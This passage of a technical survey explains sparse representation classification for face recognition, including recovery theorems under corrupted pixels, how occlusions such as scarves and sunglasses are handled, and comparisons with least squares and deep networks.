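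- The code x has no negative entries, and its number of nonzeros is at most a constant times m^(1−η) for some η > 0, so it grows more slowly than m.
- The corrupted pixels are a random subset, and the signs of their errors are random. The sizes of the errors can be anything.
- The input equals Ax + e exactly, with no further noise.

Under these assumptions, for any corrupted fraction below 100 per cent, minimising ‖x‖₁ + ‖e‖₁ recovers x and e exactly with probability tending to 1 as m goes to infinity. The same draw of the dictionary and error pattern works for every choice of active atoms.

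A rough calculation for a single exchange of atoms suggests why more pixels help. Suppose the solver replaces the correct photograph with a different one, at 8,064 pixels, ν = 0.3 and 60 per cent corruption. The swap leaves ‖x‖₁ unchanged but creates new errors on the clean pixels that add up to about 12. If the errors on the corrupted pixels are large, the swap increases some and reduces others, and the net change is typically about 0.3 in either direction. The increase on the clean pixels grows with √m, while the typical net change on the corrupted pixels stays constant. With enough pixels, the increase therefore outweighs any likely reduction, even though the clean pixels are a minority. The theorem has to rule out every combination of atoms, not just single swaps, and for this it relies on the tightness of the bouquet.

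Two of the assumptions, on the sparsity of x and the signs of its entries, impose limits that no better proof could remove entirely. Finding x requires at least as many clean pixels as x has nonzero entries. If the corrupted fraction can be arbitrarily close to 1, no fixed fraction of the pixels is guaranteed to be clean, so the number of active atoms cannot be a fixed fraction of m either. The signs matter because all the atoms point in nearly the same direction, so a positive and a negative coefficient on two atoms almost cancel. Pixel atoms can often build the faint image that is left over with a smaller ℓ1 norm. Wright and Ma report that ℓ1 minimisation generally fails in their model when the code has arbitrary signs.

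### The proof

The correct solution is the unique minimum if every small change to it raises the total. If the code changes by a small vector h, the error vector has to change by −Ah so that the input still fits. This can introduce errors at clean pixels and coefficients on unused atoms. The vector Gh lists these new errors and coefficients, with one entry per clean pixel and one per unused atom, so they add ‖Gh‖₁ to the total. The changes at corrupted pixels and to atoms already in use reduce the total by the inner product ⟨w, h⟩, which may be negative. The entry of w for each atom is the sum of that atom's values at the corrupted pixels, each multiplied by the sign of the error there, minus 1 if the atom is in use. Every small change therefore raises the total if ‖Gh‖₁ is greater than ⟨w, h⟩ for every nonzero h.

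Checking every change h is impossible, but finding one suitable vector q is enough. Suppose Gᵀq = w and every entry of q lies strictly between −1 and 1. Then ⟨w, h⟩ = ⟨q, Gh⟩, which is less than ‖Gh‖₁, so no change lowers the ℓ1 objective. Geometrically, q is the normal of a hyperplane that separates the ℓ1 ball from the set of changes that would leave the objective unchanged.

Such a q exists for the six-pixel example from the previous section. The atoms were a₁ = (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0) and a₂ = (0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1), and the input was a₁ with pixel 5 raised from 0 to 6. At pixel 5 the atoms have the values 0 and 1, and a₁ is in use, so w = (0 − 1, 1) = (−1, 1). The vector q has six entries, one each for pixels 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and one for the unused atom a₂. Setting q = (−½, −½, 0, 0, ½, ½) satisfies both equations, and no entry exceeds ½ in absolute value, so ℓ1 minimisation must return a₁.

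In the ambiguous input (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1), pixels 5 and 6 both had errors and w = (−1, 2). The entries of q for pixels 3 and 4 and for a₂ must add up to 2, while those for all four clean pixels must add up to −1. Both sums are possible only if some entries are exactly 1 or −1, which is the tie from the earlier calculation.

For a large random dictionary, Wright and Ma start with the shortest q that satisfies Gᵀq = w, found by least squares. This q usually fails because a few of its entries are too large, so they repair it in rounds. Each round cuts the oversized entries to just under 1, then adds a small correction, spread over all the entries, to restore Gᵀq = w. The correction can push other entries over the limit, but by less each time, as long as no sparse vector lies too close to the range of G.

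One simulated example had m = 3,000 pixels, 65 per cent of them corrupted, and 1,200 atoms, ten of them in use, with ν = 0.1. The vector q had 2,240 entries, one for each of the 1,050 clean pixels and 1,190 unused atoms. At the start, 39 of these entries were too large, and after five rounds none were.

As the bouquet tightens (ν shrinks), each round of repair may become less effective, but the bound on the number of rounds needed grows only as a power of 1/ν. Meanwhile, the total excess at the start shrinks exponentially in 1/ν². For small enough ν, the repair therefore succeeds with a failure probability low enough that the result holds for all choices of active atoms simultaneously.

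### Simulations and real faces

Wright and Ma also compared their method with Candes and Tao's on artificial bouquets with 500 pixels, 125 atoms, ν = 0.05 and 15 atoms in use. Candes and Tao's method and a greedy algorithm that picks atoms step by step both broke down at around 40 per cent corruption. Wright and Ma's method, which minimises ‖x‖₁ + ‖e‖₁, succeeded with high probability beyond 60 per cent.

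The difference comes from the penalty on x. Candes and Tao's method does not penalise the coefficients, so the similarity of the atoms does not affect it. In SRC, the nearly identical atoms need large coefficients to produce an image far from their mean, and large coefficients increase the penalty. Fitting the corrupted pixels with a strange mixture of faces then adds more to the penalty on x than it removes from the penalty on the error.

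In further simulations, the fraction of errors that the method corrected rose steadily as m went from 100 to 1,600. Tightening the bouquet by lowering ν from 0.9 to 0.5 raised this fraction by about 15 percentage points. When the number of active atoms grew as 5 per cent of m, contrary to the theorem's assumption, a sharp limit appeared near 60 per cent corruption.

Wright and Ma repeated the test with the Yale faces, increasing the resolution from 34 × 30 to 96 × 84 pixels and the number of people from 4 to 38 together. The method again corrected a larger fraction of errors with each increase in size. The test images were artificial. Each was a weighted sum of seven training photographs of one person, so that they could check whether the method had found the right x. Such an image fits the linear model perfectly, unlike a new photograph.

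Real faces break several of the assumptions:

- Photographs are not Gaussian scatter around one mean. They cluster by person, and two photographs of the same person can be much more alike than the model allows.
- The Yale bouquet has ν of about 0.3, and the steps of the proof require ν below 1/9.
- The test photographs had more extreme lighting than the training photographs, so the best code for them probably has some negative entries.
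- New photographs contain noise, shadows and highlights as well as the corruption.
- Even in the random-pixel experiment the signs of the errors were not fully random. A random value placed on a dark pixel is nearly always too bright.

The limit on the size of the code is easily met, since there are only about 19 photographs of each person, whatever the resolution. Wright and colleagues later wrote that the theorem suggests, but does not prove, that the method will correct large fractions of errors in faces, which seems right. The theorem explains why near-parallel atoms need not be an obstacle and why high resolution helps, but it cannot predict a rate for any particular database. It also does not apply to a scarf, because the pixels a scarf covers are neither scattered nor random.

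### Guarantees for a fixed share of errors

Later work proved similar results for other dictionaries. Li (2011), in *Compressed Sensing and Matrix Completion with Constant Proportion of Corruptions*, studied a Gaussian matrix with mean zero and more columns than rows, which has no bouquet. Earlier results for such matrices gave ‖x‖₁ and ‖e‖₁ equal weight and did not allow for a fixed fraction of errors as the problem grew. Li multiplied ‖e‖₁ by a weight λ = 1/√(log(n/m) + 1), which allows more errors by penalising them less. The weight is 1 when n = m and about 0.42 when there are a hundred times as many atoms as measurements.

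With this weight, some fixed fraction α of the measurements can be corrupted, and the code can have up to αm/(log(n/m) + 1) nonzero entries. The guarantee holds for every such code and every such error at once, including errors that an adversary designs after seeing the matrix. It also allows for small noise in every measurement; the solution is then off by at most a constant times the size of the noise. Li's theorem gives no value for α. Wright and Ma's theorem covers any fraction below 100 per cent, but only for random errors.

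Nguyen and Tran (2011), in *Exact recoverability from dense corrupted observations via L1 minimization*, studied matrices made of randomly chosen rows of an orthogonal matrix, such as the one that computes a Fourier transform. The errors in the measurements fall at random positions and may have any signs and sizes. In the abstract, they describe recovery with nearly 100 per cent of the measurements corrupted, but their theorem allows a fraction close to 0.9. The result applies to one fixed code whose nonzero entries have random signs, so it does not guarantee recovery of all codes at once.

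Nguyen and Tran also show that the method can fail when the atoms look like errors. If the orthogonal matrix is the identity, each atom is a single pixel. One gross error is enough to defeat the method, even when every measurement is available, because an active atom cannot be distinguished from a corrupted pixel. Face images closely resemble each other, but each spreads over thousands of pixels, so none looks like a single corrupted pixel.

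All of these theorems concern exact recovery. In *Robustness to Sparse Adversarial Corruption in Arbitrary Linear Measurements*, Halder, Reiffers-Masson and colleagues (2025) asked what can still be recovered when exact recovery is impossible. In their first example, five measurements of five unknowns have the values s, t, s + t, s and t, where s is the average of the first three unknowns and t is the average of the other two. Even clean data do not determine the five unknowns. But if an adversary changes any one measurement, a majority vote among the five still gives s and t.

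When q measurements are corrupted, the part of x that can be recovered with certainty is the part that stays determined no matter which 2q rows of A are deleted. The number is 2q because two values of x that each explain the data with q errors can disagree in up to 2q measurements. Computing this part is NP-hard for arbitrary matrices. For Gaussian matrices, though, all of x can be recovered when q is at most (m − n)/2, and none of it can when q is larger.

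For a Gaussian dictionary with the dimensions of the Yale experiment, 8,064 pixels and 717 atoms, the threshold is about 45.6 per cent corruption. The result of Halder and colleagues covers any function of x, so above this threshold an adversary could also hide who is in the picture if x may be any vector. Knowing that x uses only the 19 or so photographs of a single person raises the limit only to just under half. SRC can therefore tolerate 60 or 70 per cent corruption only when no adversary has chosen the errors.

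### The right class from the wrong code

Exact recovery is sufficient for recognition, because if x has weight only on the correct person's photographs, that person's residual is zero and everyone else's is positive. Recognition does not require exact recovery, however, and exact recovery hardly ever happens with real photographs.

The previous section showed that the residual of class i is the length of what all the other classes contribute to the reconstruction. If vⱼ = Aⱼxⱼ is the part that class j contributes, then

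rᵢ = ‖y − e − vᵢ‖₂ = ‖Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ‖₂

The correct class c therefore wins if, for every other class i,

‖Σⱼ≠c vⱼ‖₂ < ‖Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ‖₂

In *Sparse Representation Classification Beyond ℓ1 Minimization and the Subspace Assumption*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2015) proved the same condition for a version of SRC without an error vector. Their version fits the input to the chosen atoms by least squares, which leaves a misfit perpendicular to all of them. This misfit adds the same amount to every class's squared residual, so it doesn't change the ranking.

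With two classes, the residual of class 1 is ‖v₂‖₂ and that of class 2 is ‖v₁‖₂, so the classifier chooses class 1 exactly when ‖v₁‖₂ > ‖v₂‖₂. It chooses the class with the larger reconstructed part, even if the other class also has some weight.

With three or more classes, the largest part can lose. Suppose the parts are v₁ = (0, 3), v₂ = (2, 0) and v₃ = (1.5, 0). The residuals are 3.5 for class 1, 3.35 for class 2 and 3.61 for class 3, so class 2 wins although its part has length 2 and that of class 1 has length 3. Classes 2 and 3 point the same way, and together they count against class 1. To see the general rule, let R be the sum of all the parts other than those of c and i. Squaring both sides of the winning condition gives

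‖v_c‖² + 2⟨v_c, R⟩ > ‖vᵢ‖² + 2⟨vᵢ, R⟩

so a class gains from agreeing with the rest of the reconstruction as well as from being large.

In a bouquet, every part points in nearly the same direction, which simplifies the condition. Suppose that every atom lies within a distance ν of a mean vector of length 1, and that the code has no negative entries. Let s be the correct person's share of the total weight in x. The correct person's residual is then at most (1 + ν)(1 − s) times the total weight. Every other residual is at least (1 − ν)s times the total weight, because it includes the correct person's part. So the correct person is certain to have the smallest residual if s is greater than (1 + ν)/2. For ν = 0.3, this threshold is 65 per cent, so the method still identifies the correct person when slightly more than a third of the weight falls on other people's photographs, however the rest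 is spread over the correct person's.

This margin helps to explain how SRC copes with data that violate its linear model. Weaver and Saito (2016), in *Improving Sparse Representation-Based Classification Using Local Principal Component Analysis*, give the example of the AR photographs, in which people change their expressions. No weighted sum of neutral photographs reproduces a smile exactly, yet SRC often did better than a standard classifier, the support vector machine. SRC codes the image over all the people at once, so photographs of others can make up for what the right person's photographs cannot reproduce. The same happens when there are too few photographs of the right person. Weaver and Saito also count this as a weakness, because the other people's contribution can grow large enough to determine the answer, especially when the classes lie close together.

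Shen and colleagues proved that their classifier is consistent, meaning that its error rate approaches the best possible one, here zero, as the training set grows. They assume that the images of each class lie in their own subspace. They also impose what they call the angle condition, that no class's subspace shares any direction with the combined span of all the others, so no mixture of other people's photographs can perfectly reproduce a photograph of the right person. The proof is for a variant that first picks the atoms with the largest inner products with the input and then fits them by least squares, so the result does not require ℓ1 minimisation.

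The angle condition is hard to meet in small images. If each of the 38 people in the Yale database needs about nine dimensions, their subspaces need about 342 in total to be linearly independent. An image of 96 × 84 pixels has enough dimensions, but one of 12 × 10 pixels has only 120, so the condition must fail at that size. SRC still recognised most uncorrupted photographs of that size, so the condition is not necessary for good recognition, although it is sufficient in the long run.

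Shen and colleagues extended the result to damaged data, in which some pixels of an image are set to zero. If the same pixels are always missing within a class, the classifier remains consistent as long as the remaining pixels satisfy the angle condition. If pixels go missing at random, the pixels that are never affected must satisfy the condition alone, so the guarantee no longer holds when any pixel can go missing. In their simulation with ten dimensions and three classes, the error in that case stayed high even with 1,000 training examples, but it fell almost to zero when three dimensions were always clean. SRC withstood 60 per cent random corruption in experiments where any pixel could be hit, but the classifier that Shen and colleagues analysed has no error vector to represent the damage.

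## Sunglasses, scarves and other connected occlusions

SRC fails with fewer damaged pixels when they form a single patch. Wright and colleagues measured this with the same Extended Yale B photographs and dictionary as in the random-pixel test, but covered a randomly placed block of each test photograph with an unrelated picture, such as one of a baboon.

| Share of pixels damaged | Random pixels | One block |
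|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 99.8% |
| 30% | 100% | 98.5% |
| 40% | 100% | 90.3% |
| 50% | 100% | 65.3% |

With half of the face covered, SRC misidentifies the person in about 157 of the 453 photographs, but it makes no mistakes when the same number of damaged pixels are scattered. The position of the patch also matters. In a test described in a patent application by SRC's inventors, published on Justia, recognition was 98.7 per cent when a black patch over a fifth of the image hid the nose, and 95.6 per cent when it hid the eyes and eyebrows.

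The AR database contains photographs of people wearing real sunglasses and scarves. The sunglasses cover an estimated 20 to 30 per cent of the image, and the scarves 40 to 50 per cent. At 80 × 60 pixels, SRC recognised 87 per cent of 200 photographs with sunglasses but only 59.5 per cent of 200 with scarves. Wright and colleagues also tested it at 165 × 120 pixels, with five training photographs per person. It recognised 75 to 90 per cent of the faces in sunglasses, depending on the lighting, and 65 to 68 per cent of those in scarves. Higher resolution had helped greatly against random corruption, but it helped little with scarves.

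### Why a patch is harder than scattered damage

Wright and colleagues explain the gap with two thresholds from the theory of ℓ1 minimisation. The strong threshold is the largest share of damaged entries at which the method succeeds whatever their positions and signs, while the weak threshold is the largest share at which it succeeds for almost all random positions and signs. The strong threshold is lower because the method must succeed on even the worst pattern. The limits of 23.9 and 100 per cent for Candes and Tao's decoder differ for the same reason.

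For SRC's dictionary with m pixels, ℓ1 minimisation can be guaranteed to recover at most (m + 1)/3 nonzero entries in x and e together, so no guarantee for all patterns of occlusion can extend beyond about a third of the image. For the Yale dictionary, SRC's inventors estimated the limit at about 1,185 entries, or some 14 per cent of the 8,064 pixels. SRC still identifies nearly everyone when a picture of a baboon covers 30 per cent of the image, because that picture is not the worst possible pattern and because recognition requires only the correct identity, not exact recovery of x and e.

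SRC ignores pixel positions, so shuffling the pixels of the input and of every atom in the same way would not change its result. These thresholds therefore have nothing to do with pixels being neighbours. A patch is harder to handle because its errors tend to have the same sign, and because a combination of faces can often approximate a smooth dark or bright region.

A ten-pixel face shows the effect. The first six pixels are the upper face and the last four are the mouth and chin. Person 1 is evenly bright, so a₁ is 1 at every pixel. Person 2 has a dark beard and more contrast in the upper face, so a₂ = (1.4, 0.6, 1.4, 0.6, 1.4, 0.6, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3). In one photograph, person 1 wears a black scarf, which sets the last four pixels to 0. In another, noise sets them to 0, 2, 0 and 2. Both change the same four pixels, each by 1. The table gives ‖x‖₁ + ‖e‖₁ for the best code that uses each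 person alone.

| Damage | Person 1, x = (1, 0) | Person 2, x = (0, 5/7) |
|---|---|---|
| Scarf | 5 | 3.3 |
| Noise | 5 | 6.4 |

The smaller total in each row is also the minimum over all mixtures, so SRC identifies the face as person 1 under the noise and person 2 under the scarf. Making the lower face darker reduces all four errors from the scarf, but under the noise it reduces two errors and increases the other two by the same amount.

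SRC made this mistake on real photographs. In one failure from the AR database, it gave the largest coefficient to a photograph of a bearded man, whose mouth region most resembled the scarf, and another large coefficient to one of a screaming woman.

The choice of training photographs also affects the threshold. For pairs of expressions from the AR database, the inventors estimated a limit of 585 nonzero entries with neutral and happy faces but only 421 with neutral and angry faces, which look much alike. More varied photographs help against occlusion because their atoms are less similar to each other, and they also cover more of the conditions that a test image might show. But even the best pair's limit is far below the nearly 2,000 pixels that a scarf hides at this resolution.

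### Voting by blocks

The 2009 paper's remedy was to divide the face into eight blocks of 20 × 30 pixels and apply SRC to each block separately, with its own error vector. The system discards a block if no person accounts for at least 26 per cent of the total weight in its code, then takes a majority vote among the rest. This raised the recognition rate from 59.5 to 93.5 per cent for scarves and from 87 to 97.5 per cent for sunglasses. A scarf that covers 40 per cent of the image may cover the lower blocks completely but leave the upper ones almost clean and therefore easy to classify.

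Dividing the image into blocks works well only when the occlusion fills some blocks and leaves others clear. Wright and colleagues called the choice of partition somewhat arbitrary. Gan, Liu and colleagues (2012) reported in *The problem of how to partition on block SRC algorithm under sunglasses* that accuracy changes with the number of blocks and how they divide the face.

Small blocks also contain less information. Lai and Jiang (2012), in *Modular Weighted Global Sparse Representation for Robust Face Recognition*, found that block methods did much worse than coding the whole face when images were 10 × 12 pixels and each block had only 15 pixels. Block methods also did worse on smiles, anger and screams, which change most of the blocks a little.

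Another weakness of majority voting is that a covered block counts as much as a clean one if it escapes the filter. Lai and Jiang therefore weight each block by how concentrated its code is on one person and how large its misfit is. Both measurements are needed because a mixture of many people can reproduce some covered blocks almost exactly, which gives a small misfit but a spread-out code. Other covered blocks lie nearer to one person's photographs than to anyone else's, which gives a concentrated code but a large misfit. They then code the whole face again, which preserves the relations between blocks that voting discards. Their method beat both plain SRC and block voting on the AR coverings and expressions.

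### From the error vector to pixel weights

SRC requires y = Ax + e to hold exactly, so e has to absorb ordinary noise as well as the scarf. A more tolerant version allows a small misfit and minimises

½‖y − Ax − e‖₂² + λ‖e‖₁

plus the usual penalty on x. The error vector can be eliminated from this problem one pixel at a time. Hold x fixed and let r be the difference between one pixel of y and the same pixel of Ax. The pixel's entry of e then has to minimise ½(r − e)² + λ|e|.

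Suppose r is positive. For e > 0 the derivative is e − r + λ, which is zero at e = r − λ. This is a valid solution only if r is larger than λ; otherwise the minimum is at e = 0. Negative values of r work in the same way with the signs reversed. Substituting the solutions back gives the cost of the pixel:

- ½r² if |r| ≤ λ
- λ|r| − ½λ² if |r| > λ

Using an explicit error vector with an ℓ1 penalty is equivalent to fitting x alone with the Huber loss, a standard tool of robust statistics that is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. Mateos and Giannakis (2012), in *Robust PCA as Bilinear Decomposition With Outlier-Sparsity Regularization*, proved the equivalence for a problem in which whole observations may be bad, and noted that an entry-by-entry version suits images with bad pixels. If λ is very large, the fit is ordinary least squares. As λ approaches zero, nearly every pixel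 falls in the linear part, and the fit approaches that of SRC, which uses the sum of absolute errors.

The Huber fit is also a weighted least-squares fit whose weights depend on the errors. A pixel with error r has weight 1 if |r| ≤ λ and λ/|r| otherwise. Once |r| exceeds λ, the pixel's pull on the solution, which is the weight times the error, stays at λ however large the error becomes, as under ℓ1. The pulls of several thousand scarf pixels in the same direction therefore add up.

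The regularized robust coding of Yang and colleagues generalises this step by choosing the weight function first and estimating its parameters from the errors in the input. An earlier version, robust sparse coding, kept the ℓ1 penalty on x, which made it slower. The logistic weights in the previous account of their method correspond to the loss

ρ(r) = (1/2μ) [ln(1 + exp(μδ)) − ln(1 + exp(μδ − μr²))]

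For small errors this is almost exactly ½r², and for large errors it levels off at about δ/2. The table shows the value of each loss for one pixel, with λ = 1, δ = 1 and μ = 8.

| Error r | Least squares, ½r² | Huber | Logistic weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 99.5 | 0.5 |

With logistic weights, every badly wrong pixel adds about the same amount to the loss, so the loss approximately counts the wrong pixels, as an ℓ0 penalty on e would. Once the algorithm has classified the scarf's pixels as wrong, they no longer distort the fit. But the result still depends on the first fit, which a scarf can pull towards the bearded man.

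Yang and colleagues assume that the errors at different pixels are independent, which is false for a scarf. *Nuclear Norm based Matrix Regression with Applications to Face Recognition with Occlusion* treats the error as an image instead of a list. It penalises the nuclear norm of that image, the sum of its singular values, which is small when the rows are nearly multiples of each other. An error of constant value on an upright rectangle has rank one, however many pixels it covers, so its penalty is much smaller than that for the same number of scattered errors. The advantage shrinks for a slanted or patterned covering, whose error has a higher rank, and scattered corruption has almost full rank. *Robust and Low-Rank Representation for Fast Face Identification with Occlusions* combines the nuclear norm penalty with pixel weights. Dong (2019), in *Low Rank Laplacian Uniform Mixed Model for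 Robust Face Recognition*, uses a low-rank term for connected damage and a separate heavy-tailed distribution for random errors.

### Expecting damaged pixels to be neighbours

SRC ignores which pixels lie next to each other. *Face Recognition With Contiguous Occlusion Using Markov Random Fields* (Zhou, Wagner and colleagues, 2009) adds this information with a Markov random field, a probability model in which each variable depends directly only on its neighbours. Each variable here labels one pixel as clean or covered. Two neighbours add β to the score of a labelling if their labels match and subtract β if they differ. The score also depends on whether each pixel's brightness error, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, exceeds a threshold τ. An error above τ favours "covered" by |ln τ|, and an error below τ favours "clean" by 2|ln τ|.

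With β = 3 and τ = 0.05, these two amounts are 3 and 6. The penalty for disagreeing with all four neighbours is therefore 24. As a result, a single bad pixel in a clean area keeps the label "clean", and a scarf pixel that happens to match the skin is labelled "covered" like the rest of the scarf.

The algorithm works on one person at a time:

1. Label every pixel clean.
2. Fit that person's training photographs to the clean pixels, with no negative coefficients, by minimising the ℓ1 norm of the error.
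3. Compute the error at every pixel and find the labelling with the highest score. A method called graph cuts solves this step exactly.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the labels settle, usually after five or six rounds.

The threshold τ starts at 0.17 and falls by 0.03 per round until the number of clean pixels suddenly drops. The system then chooses the person with the smallest total error on the clean pixels divided by the square of the number of clean pixels. Dividing by the square favours matches that discard few pixels. Otherwise, the system could choose the wrong person because their photographs matched a handful of pixels. Processing each person takes about 0.3 seconds at 96 × 84 pixels, so 100 people take about half a minute.

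On Extended Yale B, with an image of a baboon covering part of each face, Zhou and colleagues recognised every face at up to 60 per cent coverage, 99.7 per cent of faces at 70 per cent and 88.5 per cent at 80 per cent. Their training set, unlike SRC's, included some of the more extreme lighting, so the comparison with the earlier block results somewhat favours them. On the AR database, with about eight training photographs for each of 100 people, they recognised 99 to 100 per cent of faces with sunglasses and up to 97.5 per cent with scarves.

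Most of that improvement remains without the neighbour assumption. With β = 0, the labels depend only on the threshold, and the method still recognised 95 per cent of the scarf images at 83 × 60 pixels, compared with 59.5 per cent for SRC. The gain must therefore come mainly from discarding bad pixels altogether and fitting one person at a time, which prevents photographs of different people from combining to imitate the scarf. The neighbours become important at low resolution. At 13 × 9 pixels, the method recognised 88 per cent of the scarf images with β = 2, but only 54 per cent with β = 0 and 76.5 per cent with β = 3.

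A wrong β can also reduce recognition at full resolution. When Zhou and colleagues hid 80 per cent of each face under many separate blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, β = 2 gave 96 per cent recognition and the strongest smoothing they tried gave 29.7 per cent. Large scarves caused a different failure. For some people, the algorithm treated the dark scarf as the face, fitting it with coefficients near zero, and labelled the real face as the covering. To address this, Zhou and colleagues added a penalty on very small coefficients for the AR data.

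Their last test used 855 photographs of 116 people, taken indoors and outdoors, with β fixed at 3. They compared the method with a faster variant of SRC.

| Test images | Number | Markov random field | SRC variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No covering | 354 | 91.4% | 99.4% |
| Eyeglasses | 118 | 90.9% | 98.3% |
| Sunglasses | 126 | 81.0% | 65.6% |
| Hats | 40 | 55.0% | 40.0% |
| Other disguises | 217 | 43.6% | 37.8% |

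The method with the neighbour assumption does better than the other on every kind of large covering but worse on uncovered faces, where it discards good pixels. Over all 855 photographs, their recognition rates are almost equal, at about 76 per cent. Whether the assumption is worth making therefore depends on how many of the people photographed have covered faces. The low rates for hats and disguises are partly due to alignment, which often failed on these images even though Zhou and colleagues started it from hand-marked points and aligned each photograph to the correct person.

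### Dictionaries of scarves and sunglasses

When the likely coverings are known, the dictionary can include atoms for them. SRC's pixel atoms can represent any covering, but they are numerous and represent a piece of a face as easily as a piece of a scarf. *Structured Occlusion Coding for Robust Face Recognition* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2015) replaces them with atoms learned from photographs of covered faces. In one illustration, the dictionary has 700 atoms for faces, 50 for sunglasses and 50 for scarves, whereas SRC would need thousands of pixel atoms. The code identifies the type of covering as well as the person.

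A covering such as a scarf replaces the face beneath it, so the vector to be learned is the difference between the covering and the hidden skin, and this difference varies with the wearer. Wen and colleagues first estimate which pixels are covered, using a procedure like that of Zhou and colleagues. They run it on the training photographs most similar to the input, so they don't need to know who is in the picture. They keep the error only inside the covered region and compress many such samples into a few atoms. They also penalise the code by groups, so it tends to use the atoms of one person and one type of covering.

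Wen and colleagues designed the method for places such as offices and schools, where the coverings are limited and predictable. An unfamiliar object has no atoms in the dictionary, so the solver can only approximate it with the wrong coverings or with other people's faces. Wright and colleagues showed the risk by testing a least-squares method with a ready-made set of scarf and sunglasses patterns. It recognised 82.5 per cent of the AR scarf images at 80 × 60 pixels. When an image of a baboon covered 40 per cent of a Yale face, the least-squares method recognised 82.6 per cent, compared with 90.3 per cent for SRC.

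### Masked faces and deep networks

Since the mid-2010s, deep neural networks trained on very large collections of photographs have replaced sparse coding as the leading method for recognizing covered faces. A network converts each face into a list of a few hundred numbers, and the system compares two faces by the distance between their lists. Such a system can work with one stored photograph per person and handles changes of pose far better than SRC.

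The COVID-19 pandemic prompted the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to test face recognition on masked faces. In July 2020 it reported on 89 commercial algorithms developed before masks were common. NIST drew masks digitally onto photographs and compared them with unmasked photographs of the same people. The best algorithms failed to match about 5 per cent of the pairs, compared with 0.3 per cent without masks, and many otherwise competent ones failed on 20 to 50 per cent. Masks did not generally increase wrong matches between different people. By December 2020, NIST had tested 65 newer algorithms, and the best error rates on masked faces were between 2.4 and 5 per cent.

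These figures are not comparable with the 97.5 per cent for scarves on the AR database. NIST tested whether algorithms could tell if two photographs showed the same person, with a strict limit on false matches, using photographs of about a million people. The AR test involved identifying each face as one of 100 people, with about eight aligned photographs of each in the dictionary. A network trained on masked faces also relies on an assumption about the covering, like an occlusion dictionary, and masks are far more uniform than hats, hands or disguises.

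In 2025 and 2026, networks trained with masked faces are the usual solution for border control, phones and large databases, while research on sparse coding continues on a smaller scale. *Robust face recognition based on the wing loss and the ℓ1 regularization* (2025) still represents a covered face as a combination of training photographs, but measures the error with the wing loss, which grows logarithmically for small errors and linearly for large ones. Because of the linear part, every large error has the same constant influence on the fit, as under ℓ1, so the paper also proposes a version that gives suspect pixels lower weights.

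The approach remains useful for access control with a small, fixed group of people, since it needs no large training set and adding a person only means adding columns to the dictionary. It also produces a map of the pixels it treated as damaged, which a person can inspect. Adding an error vector to a network's output would not produce such a map, because each number in that output depends on much of the image, as with random projections.

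## Whether sparse coefficients are needed

SRC penalizes the ℓ1 norm of both the error vector e and the code x. Undamaged images need no e, so SRC has to run an iterative solver on each one only because of the penalty on x. In 2011 two research groups argued that face recognition does not need this penalty.

### Least squares on every pixel

SRC assumes that a person's training photographs are enough to build any other photograph of that person. Shi, Eriksson and colleagues (2011), in *Is face recognition really a compressive sensing problem?*, tested this on the AR database, which has 26 photographs of each of 100 people. (Compressive sensing is the recovery of a sparse vector from few measurements.) If 13 photographs were enough for each person, a matrix of all 2,600 photographs would have rank 1,300 at most, and its singular values would drop sharply at that point. They found no sharp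 drop anywhere.

As explained earlier, the pooled matrix is a poor test of one person's images. Its singular values would drop sharply only if each person's images fitted exactly into 13 dimensions. If the fit is only approximate, each person's singular values taper off gradually, and pooling 100 people gives a smooth curve.

Shi and colleagues also argued that the method itself makes the codes sparse. They coded a photograph over 1,300 others by ℓ1 minimisation, using random projections as features. With 1,299 features the code was dense, with coefficients in the tens, and with 300 features most coefficients were zero. The 300-feature result supports their argument, because an ℓ1 solution of 300 equations never needs more than 300 nonzero entries, so at least 1,000 of the 1,300 coefficients can be zero whatever the photograph shows. The dense code is weaker evidence, because 1,299 equations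 in 1,300 unknowns leave almost no choice of solution. The solver must reproduce all the noise exactly, and a combination of nearly parallel photographs can do that only with large coefficients of opposite sign.

Shi and colleagues' most lasting point is that the need for robustness does not justify a sparse x, because minimising ‖y − Ax‖₁, known as ℓ1 regression, resists gross errors without any penalty on x. They did not test ℓ1 regression, which they considered computationally demanding, and left it to future work.

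They tested ordinary least squares instead, which has the solution x = (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀy. To compute it efficiently, they factored A as QR, where Q has perpendicular columns of length 1 and R is upper triangular, which gives x = R⁻¹Qᵀy. The system computes R⁻¹Qᵀ once, and each new photograph then takes a single matrix multiplication. As in SRC, the method picks the class with the smallest residual. *Learning Locality-Constrained Collaborative Representation for Face Recognition* (2012) points out that the method needs more pixels than training photographs, because otherwise AᵀA has no inverse. Full-size AR images have 19,800 pixels, far more than the 1,300 photographs in the dictionary.

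Shi and colleagues split the photographs of each person at random into training and test halves and repeated this ten times.

| Method | AR | Extended Yale B |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares, all pixels | 95.89% | 98.91% |
| ℓ1 minimisation, 300 random features | 93.12% | 96.63% |
| Nearest subspace | 92.32% | 96.87% |

Least squares took 2.71 seconds to compute the codes of all 1,300 AR test photographs, and ℓ1 minimisation took 5,519 seconds, over 2,000 times as long. Computing the class residuals took another 69 seconds for least squares and 91 for ℓ1 minimisation, so least squares was about 78 times faster overall. Shi and colleagues cut the 69 seconds to 0.88 by computing the residuals from eight random projections instead of 19,800 pixels, and the recognition rate was still 95.57 per cent.

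For disguised faces, they trained on the 1,400 photographs of uncovered faces and added 152 artificial atoms, each a grey square on a black background, to represent whatever covered the face. Least squares recognised 78.5 per cent of the faces with sunglasses and 79.5 per cent of those with scarves. ℓ1 minimisation with 300 random features and the same added atoms recognised 40.2 and 55.2 per cent.

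### Coding over all the people at once

The other group, Zhang, Yang and colleagues, argued that SRC succeeds mainly because it codes a photograph over everyone's images together. They first made this argument in 2011 and extended it in *Collaborative Representation based Classification for Face Recognition* (2012), which Yi Ma, one of SRC's inventors, co-authored.

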